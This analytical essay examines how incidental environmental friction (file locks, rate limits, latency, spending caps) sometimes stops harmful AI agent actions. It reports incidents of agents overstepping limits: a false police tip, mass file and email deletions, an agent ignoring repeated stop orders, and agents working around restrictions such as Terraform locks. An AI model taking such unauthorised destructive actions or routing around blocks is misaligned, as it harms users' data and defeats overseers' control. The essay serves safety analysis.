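# Incidental Friction as a Hidden Safety Factor in AI Agent Deployments

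## How AI agents act and what can stop an action

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by issuing commands to software tools. Companies use agents to write software, manage files and run online services, and an agent may work for hours between human checks. Sometimes an agent attempts an out-of-scope action, which is one its operator has not authorised, such as deleting another team's data. The attempt may fail because of a safeguard, which is a control that someone put in place, or knowingly maintains, to prevent that kind of harm. It may also fail because a file was open or a server was overloaded. These are examples of incidental friction, meaning features of the environment that block, slow, cap or expose a harmful action although nobody relies on them for that purpose.

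Telling friction from a safeguard requires some knowledge of how a command gets from the model to the thing it changes.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called a harness, that turns the text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command on the computer. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user instruction can set off hundreds of commands.

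Claude Code, the equivalent product from the AI company Anthropic, runs on the same cycle. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks it to fix failing tests. The model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Each result goes back to the model automatically, and the number of rounds is unlimited unless the developer sets a maximum.

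When a command fails, the error message becomes part of the model's prompt, like any other command output, and the agent can often use it to decide what to do next. Anthropic notes that after a denied command, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

### One command on its way to a shared server

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to free up space on a file server that several teams share. The agent finds a large folder called "atlas-old", which belongs to another team that still needs it. Nobody has authorised the agent to touch the folder. The server takes deletion requests over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, and its operating system then removes the files.

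The model may never issue the command. Developers train models to decline some requests, and the model might also see from the folder's contents that someone is still using it. When a Claude model declines a request outright, the harness records "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. If the model picks a different folder instead, the log contains no attempt on atlas-old.

Once the model has produced the command, the harness can hold it for review. The reviewer may be a person, a small script that checks each command against fixed rules, or a second AI model. Anthropic began making the second model its default reviewer in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated reviewer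 blocked 89%, missing about one in nine. The agent can keep working after a refusal. OpenAI says that a denial in Codex comes with an instruction to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask.

If Anthropic's server-side check fails to return a verdict on an action, for example because it took too long, Claude Code blocks the action. A slow connection could save atlas-old this way, but only because engineers had decided in advance to treat a missing verdict as a reason to block.

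The next possible barrier is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. Engineers use sandboxes to limit the damage a faulty or hostile program can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex has a sandbox by default. The operating system typically confines the agent to its current project folder, and network access is off until someone enables it. With those settings, the request to delete atlas-old would never leave the agent's computer. But an agent that tidies a shared server needs to reach that server, so its operator has to allow that access. The sandbox may also cover less than an operator assumes. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

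If the request reaches the server, the server checks the agent's credential, a password, key or token that proves who is calling. Administrators issue credentials so that people who share a system can't read or change each other's data. MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference for web developers, distinguishes two failures at this point. Error 401 means that the caller hasn't proved its identity, and error 403 means that the server has identified the caller but the caller has no right to the resource. The server rejects the command if the agent's account can't delete other teams' folders, but accepts it if the operator has lent the agent an administrator's credential.

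The server may also have a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given period. Owners set these caps so that one heavy user can't take up all the capacity. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines the error for exceeding a rate limit, gives the example of a website that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. An agent that has spent the last half hour listing folders could use up its allowance just before it tries to delete one. Even without a cap, a server with more work than it can handle may return error 503, "service unavailable", so the deletion could fail because of traffic that comes entirely from other people.

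If the server accepts the request, its operating system starts removing files, but a lock may block the deletion. A lock reserves a file, table or other resource for one user or process at a time. Programmers need locks because two programs that change the same data at once can overwrite each other's work. Windows protects open files in a similar way. According to Microsoft's *DeleteFile function (winbase.h)*, a deletion fails while another program has the file open, unless that program opened the file in a mode that allows deletion. Common causes include an antivirus scan and another machine on the network, according to an explanation by Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, reported by TechSpot.

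Linux, which runs many servers, handles the same situation differently. The Linux manual page *unlink(2)* explains that a deletion removes a file's name at once, even while a program has the file open. The contents stay on the disk until the last such program closes the file, but nobody can find them by name any more. The deletion can still fail for other reasons, such as missing permissions, a read-only disk, or a setting that makes the file unchangeable. So having a file open in a program often protects it from deletion on a Windows server, but usually not on a Linux server. Whoever chose the operating system probably did so for reasons unrelated to AI agents. The protection can also be partial, because deleting a folder removes its files one by one, and an open file may survive while the others are deleted.

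Time is the last thing that can get in the way of an action. Latency is the time between issuing a command and its taking effect. Some of it comes from distance and processing, and some from design, as when a server puts a job in a queue to run later with others. A timeout is the longest that a program will wait for a reply. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that timeouts are needed because every waiting request ties up memory and connections, and enough of them can exhaust a server. The same article warns that a request that times out may still have taken effect, so the agent's log could show a failed deletion when atlas-old is already gone.

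### Automatic retries

Many of these failures never reach the model because other software handles them first. A call to an online service can fail even when the request is valid. *Retries*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, lists a lost connection and a burst of simultaneous requests among the causes. Client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to call a service, therefore send the same request again after a short wait, which is called an automatic retry.

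Under the rules in AWS's *Retry behavior*, which users of most AWS tools must for now switch on themselves, the library makes up to three attempts by default. It sets the wait before each retry as

wait = r × min(20 seconds, base × 2ⁿ)

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for brief faults, such as a dropped connection or a 503 error, and one second when the service has rejected the request under a rate limit. The doubling gives a struggling service time to recover, and the random factor keeps a thousand clients from all coming back at the same instant. A request that succeeds on its third attempt has waited, on average, about 75 milliseconds in the case of brief faults and 1.5 seconds in the case of a rate limit.

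The library does not retry after errors such as "access denied", since the same request would fail again. A missing permission would therefore stop the deletion of atlas-old however many retries the library allowed, while an overload that clears within a tenth of a second would hardly delay it. The library also reports only the final outcome to the program that called it, so if two attempts fail and a third succeeds, the agent sees only the success.

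The agent loop then adds its own retries. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a system with five layers of software, each of which tries a failing call three times, so the bottom layer receives 3⁵, or 243, times the normal load. An agent is one more layer on top. If the model orders the deletion three times and the software library makes three attempts each time, the server gets nine requests. Unlike a software library, a model can change the request between tries, using a different command or a different route to the same folder.

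### What an error message leaves open

If the deletion fails and the log shows an error, how would anyone know whether a safeguard or an accident saved the folder?

When a reviewer refuses a command, the harness returns a rejection message, so anyone who reads the log can see that a control worked. The log is less informative when an action is stopped further along the path. An error there usually shows which mechanism stopped the action (no permission, file in use, too many requests), but not why the mechanism was there or whether anyone was relying on it. Each entry below could have either of the two invented histories given for it.

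| Log entry | Somebody meant to stop such a deletion | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | An administrator withheld delete rights to protect the other team's data | An administrator never finished setting up the agent's account |
| File in use | An archiving program holds the files open so that nothing can remove them | An antivirus scan is reading one of the files |
| Too many requests | The server's owner capped deletions to contain faulty scripts | The agent's own searches used up a general traffic allowance |
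| Service unavailable | An operator noticed the agent and took the server offline | The nightly backup left no spare capacity |
| Timed out | An engineer added a delay to large deletions so that someone could cancel them | The network was slow |

Even the mechanism that stopped an action can be hard to identify. MDN notes that a server may return "not found" instead of "forbidden" to hide a resource's existence from an unauthorised caller. Nottingham and Fielding expressly allow a server under heavy load to drop connections instead of returning a rate-limit error, but a dropped connection could equally be a network fault. On Windows, "access denied" can mean that a program tried to delete a read-only file, which stays in place, or that it tried to open a file already marked for deletion, which Windows will remove once the last program closes it.

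Finding the cause therefore takes more than the error message. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They focus mainly on events that cause harm, and say an unavailable tool can contribute to one. In their example, a rate limit keeps a customer-support agent from looking up an order history, so the customer gets generic advice. On the shared server, a rate limit could instead prevent harm by keeping atlas-old intact. The other team would then have lost nothing, so they would have no reason to ask for an investigation.

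## What counts as incidental friction

Suppose the agent does order the deletion of atlas-old, and the folder is still there the next morning. Incidental friction saved it only if four things are true:

1. The agent attempted a harmful action.
2. A feature of the environment prevented the harm or reduced it.
3. People kept that feature for some other reason.
4. Nobody counted on it to protect against that kind of harm.

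### The four conditions

The first condition excludes anything that happens before the agent issues a command. If the model declines the request or picks a different folder, the environment has nothing to block. The condition also excludes a lock that delays someone's legitimate work, which is friction in the everyday sense but protects no one. The agent doesn't have to intend harm. If it wrongly takes atlas-old for rubbish and orders its deletion, it has attempted a harmful action, even if the mistake was reasonable. One drawback is that the condition excludes attempts that friction prevented from being made at all. An agent might avoid a server because its earlier requests there timed out, and the slow server would then have prevented an attempt that appears in no log.

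The second condition separates the environment, meaning everything outside the model, from the model. A feature must be something that would act the same way again. A colleague's habit of leaving a spreadsheet open all day, every day is a feature, but a power cut at just the right second is luck. The feature must also act before the harm is complete, though it needn't prevent all of it. If an agent deletes half a folder before it hits a cap on requests, the cap has protected the other half.

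The third condition depends on what people keep a feature for. It can't depend on whether the feature is deliberate, because nearly every part of a computer system was designed on purpose. The same feature can also count differently for different harms. A lock that stops two users from overwriting each other's edits is a safeguard against garbled files, but at most friction against an agent that deletes them. One way to check is to ask whether the feature's owner would call it a malfunction if the harmful action got through. The condition rules out any control that people keep against the harm in question, even one they distrust. For example, a deletion filter that a company installed to satisfy an auditor is still a safeguard when it blocks a deletion, even if the company's engineers thought it was useless.

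The fourth condition is that nobody relied on the friction when deciding that the agent was safe enough to run. If an administrator gives the agent wide access because some program always has the archive open at night, the open archive is part of the safety plan. Its protection is then no longer incidental, whatever the program is for.

### One deletion, five outcomes

The same delete command can have several outcomes in which the other team still has its data. An administrator wrote the access policy in the table to protect other teams' folders.

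| What happens | Conditions that fail | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The policy denies the command | 3 and 4 | Safeguard |
| Another program has the file open | None | Incidental friction |
| The agent mistypes the path | 2 | Agent error |
| The disk is slow, and a person stops the job | None for the disk; 2 for the person | Friction and human rescue together |
| The deletion succeeds, and a backup restores the data | 2, 3 and 4 | Recovery |

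The open file is the plain case, at least on a Windows server. Somebody opened it to read it, and the deletion failed.

A mistyped path looks much the same from the outside, because the command fails and the folder survives. But if the agent tries to delete "atlas_old", with an underscore, the command fails because no such folder exists, not because the environment blocked it. The difference matters for predicting what happens next, since a more careful model would get the name right, while the open file would stop any model, however careful. Some errors prevent the deletion only in combination with a feature of the environment. Linux normally treats "Atlas-Old" and "atlas-old" as different names and Windows normally treats them as the same, so a capitalization error would save the folder on a Linux server but not on a Windows one.

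The slow-disk rescue also depends on two things, the time the disk allows and the colleague's judgement. Suppose the folder holds 10,000 files and the disk removes 20 a second, so the job takes 500 seconds. A colleague who notices and stops the job after 100 seconds saves 8,000 files. On a disk a hundred times as fast, the job would finish in five seconds and the colleague would be too late. Human rescue needs its own name because people can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. In the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998), a physician who studied accidents, argues that people "continuously create safety" by adapting to changing conditions, mostly in the course of ordinary work. If the company had assigned the colleague to watch the agent, however, the watching would be a safeguard.

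A backup is used after the deletion has taken effect. People make backups to recover from deletions, so a backup also fails the last two conditions. Even an accidental copy on somebody's laptop would count as recovery, because it undoes a loss instead of hindering it.

Industrial safety specialists use "recovery" more broadly. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a survey of how industries define and classify protective measures, describes four types of recovery from the study of human error. An operator may notice a mistake unprompted, a signal such as an error message may prompt the operator, a second person may catch the mistake, or the system may absorb it. By this definition, the colleague at the slow disk and the open file would both count as recovery. The narrower meaning is more useful for AI agents, because someone who restores a backup already knows that something went wrong, whereas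 an open file may block a deletion without anyone knowing.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement. Anthropic had set it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one was on the police department's site for tips about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

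The site recorded the tip, but the email announcing it went to a spam folder. The department says the tip never reached investigators.

Whether the action was out of scope is debatable. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't forbid submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless describes one of the disclosed behaviours as Claude submitting a sensitive form when it "should not have". The first condition is easier to settle, since a false sighting could misdirect a murder inquiry. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the police still received the false report.

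It is harder to say how much harm the spam filter prevented. Tips normally go to the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting, and the staff there might have thrown this one out. The filter may have spared detectives a false lead, or only saved one employee a few minutes' work. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a technology news site, attributes the small impact to the filter, but quotes a police statement that attributes it to the department's human review. The police also say that no person reviewed the tip, which would mean that the filter stopped it and the vetting was only a backup.

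The third condition is harder to apply to this case. People install spam filters to block advertising and fraud, but public forms also attract automated junk, and an AI agent's submission with no name or contact details arguably qualifies. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the blank fields triggered the filter, it was doing something close to its normal job. Still, false evidence is a different harm from clutter. If the model had added a plausible name and phone number, the email might have reached the inbox, and few people would have called that a fault in the filter.

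The police credited human review with limiting the damage, so they were probably not relying on the filter to catch invented witnesses. The deliberate filter gave incidental protection, but it also hid the false tip. Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on September 28, and the police say they heard of it on October 7, 81 days after it arrived.

Other cases from the same disclosures fit the definition less clearly. Novaknown, citing press reports, describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department form. The department processed none of them. If officials set them aside because they were incomplete, then the agents' errors and the rule requiring complete forms together protected the department, much like the capital letters in a folder name.

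In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form, expecting another confirmation page to follow. Many websites have such a page so that customers can correct a wrong date or address, and it would have given Claude one more chance to stop, but these forms didn't have one. An agent's reliance on a step is therefore not enough to make that step a safeguard.

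### When a safety team starts to rely on a billing quota

Whether a feature counts as incidental friction can also change while the feature stays the same. Suppose a finance department caps each team's spending on cloud computing at $500 a day, and the cloud provider rejects a team's requests from the time it reaches the cap until midnight. One evening an agent starts copying customer records to a server where they don't belong, and after three hours the cap cuts it off. The cap was incidental friction because finance wanted to control costs and nobody had thought about runaway agents.

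The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that a Claude model attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise and stopped only when it ran out of its computing budget. In 87% of its reasoning, the model treated the systems as part of the authorised exercise, and in only 1% did it raise the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. Without a budget, it might well have continued. The budget counts as incidental friction if the testers set it to save money, but not if they set it to keep a run from going too far.

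In the hypothetical company, a safety team later reads the log. It writes in its risk assessment that no agent can use more than $500 of computing in a day, and it drops a plan for a separate limit on copying. It doesn't tell finance. Whether the quota still counts as friction depends on which criterion we use: intent (why someone installed the feature), reliance (whether anyone now counts on it for safety) or maintenance (whether anyone looks after it for that purpose).

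| Feature | By intent | By reliance | By maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quota that nobody has connected with safety | Friction | Friction | Friction |
| A quota that the safety team counts on without telling finance | Friction | Not friction | Friction |
| A quota that finance has agreed not to change without asking the safety team | Friction | Not friction | Not friction |
| A delay on deletions that an engineer added for safety and everyone has since forgotten | Not friction | Friction | Friction |

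Industrial safety tends to identify safety barriers by intent. Sklet defines them as means planned to prevent, control or mitigate accidents, so reducing risk must be one of their purposes, though it can be a secondary one. A pipe on an oil platform counts because it keeps oil and gas out of the air, even though its main job is to carry them. His scheme has no category for an open file that blocks a deletion. The file isn't a barrier, because nobody opened it to reduce risk. It also isn't what Sklet calls a risk-influencing factor, such as an inspector's competence, because those affect accidents only indirectly and the file stops the deletion directly.

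Classifying friction by intent works well where organisations keep good records. Norway's petroleum regulator requires companies to know which barriers they have and what each is for. Few companies keep such records for every lock and quota in their software. Even with perfect records, classifying by intent would leave the quota in the same category permanently, however many safety decisions came to depend on it.

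The argument for using maintenance as the criterion is stronger. Finance can raise the cap whatever the safety team has written, so writing the quota into a safety plan makes it no more secure. Knowing who maintains a protection also helps predict whether it will still exist next month. But this criterion doesn't distinguish a team that has built its plan on the quota from one that has never heard of it. A reviewer can find the first team's mistake by reading its assessment and asking who controls the cap, while the second team has written nothing to check.

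Reliance is the better criterion because it captures this difference. Incidental friction is a problem because an agent's safety record can be better than anyone can explain. Once an explanation of the agent's safety includes the quota, the quota is no longer hidden, even if it is fragile. Reliance has to show in a decision, such as the safety team's choice to drop its plan for a copying limit, so a vague feeling that things usually fail safely shouldn't count.

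The quota that the safety team relies on without telling anyone is neither friction nor a safeguard, because nobody maintains it against runaway agents. The team is assuming the quota will stay in place, and another department could remove it without knowing that anyone relies on it. It becomes a safeguard when finance agrees to maintain it for that purpose. The forgotten delay was built to stop mistaken deletions, but it has become friction because people now keep it only out of inertia. Nobody will object if an engineer removes it to speed up the server.

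### Perrow's fortuitous buffers

Accident researchers were interested in unplanned protection long before AI agents existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns systems whose parts interact in complex ways, so that small failures can combine in ways no designer expected. These combinations are most dangerous when the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off the next.

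In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow contrasts loosely and tightly coupled systems. In a loosely coupled system, work can wait, steps can change order, other methods exist and resources have slack. Its buffers and redundancies are "fortuitously available", while those in a tightly coupled system are "designed-in, deliberate". His example of loose coupling is a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision.

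The contrast suggests that AI agents probably meet more friction on a crowded office server, with its queues and half-finished jobs, than in a streamlined system where each step immediately follows the last. Most of the protections in the streamlined system are ones that someone deliberately added.

Perrow also describes how often chance has limited industrial accidents. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there and many of the townspeople were away shopping. After the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential but lacked other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind direction or a nearby population without warning. The wind on a particular day is luck, but the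 weekend is closer to friction because it empties a plant of most of its staff every week, even though people take weekends off for reasons unrelated to safety.

The distinction between fortuitous and deliberate buffers works less well for software, because one feature can be both. A file lock is a deliberate buffer between two people editing the same file and a fortuitous one against an agent trying to delete the file.

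A more serious mismatch is that loose coupling gives an agent more ways around obstacles as well as more obstacles. At Perrow's university, spare time and alternative methods help people correct mistakes. An agent trying to finish its task can also use them to wait until a lock clears or reach the same folder by another route. According to the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the unintended actions it disclosed in October 2026 to Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping.

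Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, argues that designers should build in redundancies and all other safety measures from the start. He does not recommend depending on buffers that happen to exist.

### Hollnagel's classes of barrier

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorted barriers by how they work. As Sklet summarises the scheme, material barriers, such as walls and railings, physically prevent an action. Functional barriers set a condition that the user or system must meet before the action can go ahead. Symbolic barriers, such as signs and signals, need someone to interpret them, and that person can ignore them. Incorporeal barriers, such as rules and guidelines, have no physical presence and depend on what the user knows.

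On the shared server, an unplugged backup drive is a material barrier. The open file, the missing permission and the rate limit are functional barriers. A note in the folder that reads "Maria still needs these for the tax return" is a symbolic barrier, and it can be incidental friction if Maria wrote it for her colleagues without thinking of AI agents. A rule that the model learned in training is an incorporeal barrier, but the second condition excludes it because it belongs to the model, not the environment.

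The scheme helps show how far a protection depends on the agent's cooperation. On Windows, the open file stops the deletion regardless of how the model interprets it, but Maria's note works only if the agent reads it and takes it into account.

With language models, though, these classes overlap. An open file is a functional barrier, but the agent has to interpret the resulting error message, and may take it as a reason to stop or as a hint to try something else. Instructions are also hard to classify. A rule such as "submit nothing destructive" is incorporeal when a human employee carries it in memory, but an agent receives it as text in its prompt, which is more like a sign on a door. The tip to the Philadelphia police shows how much can depend on how the agent interprets that text.

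Hollnagel's classes also don't separate barriers by purpose. A lock that an archivist sets to protect a file and a lock that an antivirus scan happens to hold are both functional barriers. Sklet describes a distinction closer to purpose, taken from an older method of accident analysis called MORT, in which control barriers manage wanted flows of energy and safety barriers deal with unwanted ones. If requests to a server take the place of energy, a general rate limit is a control barrier, because its owner uses it to keep wanted traffic orderly. When it stops an agent's deletion, it acts as a safety barrier, though nobody installed it for that purpose.

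The functional class is also too broad to be much use on its own, since it covers nearly all the friction a software agent meets. It would include an open file, which blocks a deletion outright; a slow disk, which only delays it; a spending cap, which limits how far it can go; and an overloaded server, which may recover before the agent's next try.

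## How locks, delays, limits and busy systems reduce harm

Friction can reduce harm by preventing an action, delaying it until someone can intervene, capping how far it goes, or exposing it to people who can step in. A single feature may have several of these effects. An overloaded server, for instance, may reject some of an agent's deletions, slow down the rest and set off an alarm. It helps to separate these effects because only some of them hold when the agent tries again.

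### Preventing an action

On a Windows server, an open file can block a deletion until the file is closed. That could take all afternoon for a spreadsheet on somebody's screen, or a fraction of a second for a file that an antivirus program is scanning. Until then, repeating the delete command or trying a different one doesn't help, because Windows applies the block to every program. But the agent could close the program that has the file open. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that coding agents work on the user's own computer with the user's privileges. This means they can usually close any program the user could.

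A busy server gives less protection than an open file, because an automatic retry may succeed within seconds.

Locks also protect the records that companies use to manage their servers. Terraform, a tool from the software company HashiCorp, creates, changes and deletes servers and networks to match a written description, and it lists what it has built in a state file. Two people running Terraform at the same time could corrupt that file, so Terraform locks it before any operation that could change it. If Terraform can't get the lock, it does not continue, according to HashiCorp's *State Locking*.

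In a hypothetical case, an agent runs Terraform to destroy a group of servers while an engineer is updating them. Terraform can't get the lock because the engineer's run already holds it, so it stops before deleting anything. The lock is meant to prevent file corruption, but in this case it also keeps the agent from deleting the servers.

Such locks do block deletions in practice. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Workflow to Unlock Development Cluster Terraform State*, a page of instructions for government engineers, warns that a state lock may prevent the destruction of a development cluster, a group of servers for trying out new software. The page's sample error message gives the lock's ID, the operation that took it, the account that ran the operation and the time. No agent was involved in this example, and the engineers wanted to destroy the cluster, so the page explains how to remove the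 lock.

An agent with access to those instructions could follow them too. HashiCorp supplies a force-unlock command, which clears a lock left behind by a failed run, and an option that turns locking off for most commands. It warns users to be very careful with the command and recommends against the option. Repeating the original command fails until the engineer's run ends, but an agent that adds the option can go ahead at once. The agent could also skip Terraform and ask the cloud provider to delete the servers directly, since the provider doesn't check Terraform's lock. Windows's check on open files is harder to avoid, because it applies whichever program sends the request.

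The closest public case to a file lock stopping an agent ended in a much larger deletion than the user requested. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, asked its agent to delete one subfolder of a project. According to the user's post on Cursor's forum, *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, the agent first tried the delete command in PowerShell, a Windows program for typing commands. If that failed because a file was in use, the agent switched to an older command, rmdir. The path contained spaces and the agent got the quotation marks around it wrong, so the command deleted most of the user's profile, including the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. Neither OneDrive's recycle bin nor Windows's System Restore recovered the data.

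The user calls these steps approximate and mentions the file being in use only as a condition, so a lock may not have been involved. If one was, it prevented no harm, because the user had asked for the first deletion. It would only have led the agent to try a more dangerous command.

### Delaying an action until someone can intervene

In September 2026, a software developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer on Reddit, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other news articles recorded its contents.

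The developer works on software that analyses historical stock options data, and had given the agent 11 repair jobs. The first ten went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test changes without touching the original. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there.

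The script logged 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them from the old mirror. The rest included the project's local history in Git, the system programmers use to keep earlier versions of their work, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The script had already finished when the agent wrote to the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." These figures come from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

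The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, an average of about 468 a second. If the same files had been on a distant server, and the script had waited a tenth of a second for each deletion before sending the next, it would have deleted 10 files a second and taken about 80 minutes to finish. Someone who stopped it after 103 seconds would have lost about 1,030 files.

More generally, if N is the number of files the script can reach, r is the number it deletes per second, and t is the number of seconds before someone stops it, then

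files lost = min(N, r × t)

| Time before someone stops the script | Files lost at 468 a second | Files lost at 10 a second (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4,680 | 100 |
| 103 seconds | 48,218 | 1,030 |
| 10 minutes | 48,218 | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 48,218 | 36,000 |
| 2 hours | 48,218 | 48,218 |

A slow disk or network lowers r but does not shorten t. Somebody still has to notice the deletion, understand it and have a way to stop it. The agent may not help, because if it waits for its script to finish, a slower script delays its warning. The developer would have read "I broke something" after 80 minutes instead of 103 seconds, and the same number of files would have been gone.

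A deletion can run for a long time without anyone stepping in. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum about its coding tool Antigravity, a user quotes an agent's admission that it had deleted the project's source code. The agent said the delete command ran for more than 16 minutes, and nobody stopped it in time. The command may have done all its damage in the first few seconds and then hung, in which case stopping it later would have saved nothing. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a Cursor user describes a loss that took two to three seconds, too little time for anyone to react.

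The best public example of a delay that probably helped comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

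The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue's instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began clearing the inbox. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. She told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs, reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshots.

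The agent deleted more than 200 emails. If it removed 200 of them between her first message and her last, it averaged about one a second. At the speed of the Claude Code script, the same 200 would have been gone in less than half a second, too fast for her to stop it. The agent was slow partly because it searched for at most 20 emails at a time and had to send each command to the mail service, though neither constraint was put there to protect the inbox.

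The case combines friction with human rescue, like the earlier example of the slow disk and the attentive colleague. The rescue depended on Yue seeing the agent's commands in a chat on her phone during the deletion, understanding them, and being close enough to reach the computer on foot. The published accounts don't give the number of emails that remained, so the number saved by the delay is unknown.

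A slow disk is just as slow on a retry, but the second attempt continues from where the first one stopped. If someone interrupts the hypothetical script after 103 seconds and the agent restarts it, another 1,030 files will be lost in the next 103 seconds. The agent may also find a faster method. When most of the delay comes from waiting for replies, a script that sends 20 requests at once could cut the 80 minutes to about four.

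### Capping the extent of an action

A rate limit or quota lets an agent's first requests through and stops the rest. Suppose an agent's script starts deleting all 48,218 files on a server that accepts 1,000 deletions an hour. The server quickly deletes the first 1,000 and rejects the next request, with 98% of the files still in place.

Further attempts fail until the hour is up, when the server accepts another 1,000 deletions. A script that resumed every hour would delete the last file a little over 48 hours after the first. A limit that resets therefore only delays the harm from a persistent agent, although people are much more likely to notice within two days than within 103 seconds. A budget that doesn't renew gives better protection, because the agent can't continue until someone adds money or the agent finds another account to charge.

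e-Marketing Partner's *What the AI Inbox Cleanup Posts Aren't Telling You*, a first-person article on a marketing website, gives a possible example of a cap. The writer asked Claude to sort about 2,000 emails through a standard Gmail connection that handled one email at a time, so the job needed roughly 4,000 requests. After about 20 minutes, Claude reached the usage limit of the writer's subscription and stopped before finishing. It had already moved a batch of emails to the trash based on their senders, without reading them, and the writer needed one of them.

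Anthropic sells subscriptions with different usage limits, which exist to ration computing capacity. If Claude would otherwise have discarded other emails that the writer wanted, the limit acted as incidental friction and saved those emails. The writer doesn't claim this, and treats the limit as one more reason the job took too long. A single account on a company's marketing pages is also weak evidence.

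A cap on each request limits harm much less than a cap on the total. Each of OpenClaw's searches of Yue's inbox returned at most 20 emails, but the agent could search again as soon as it had dealt with them. The agent had also set that number itself in its search command, so nothing in the environment would have stopped it from choosing a larger one.

A timeout can also limit how much an action does, provided that it ends the command and not just the wait for it. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder. The command passed through two command-line programs, and the user's best guess is that the folder's name was lost on the way, so the deletion applied to the whole workspace. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, but almost everything in the workspace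 was already gone.

At 468 deletions a second, a command can delete about 6,550 files in 14 seconds. A 14-second timeout would have saved most of the 48,218 files in the Claude Code case, but it would do little to protect a project with only a few thousand. In the Codex case, the workspace folder also survived, though it was empty. The user attributes its survival to a Windows rule against removing a folder while a command is running in it.

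Caps on the number of requests rest on an assumption that harm grows with that number. The assumption failed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task to Cursor's agent, which was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a practice version of the live system. Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, follows Crane's account of what happened next:

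1. The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume. A volume is a virtual disk, and this one was at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
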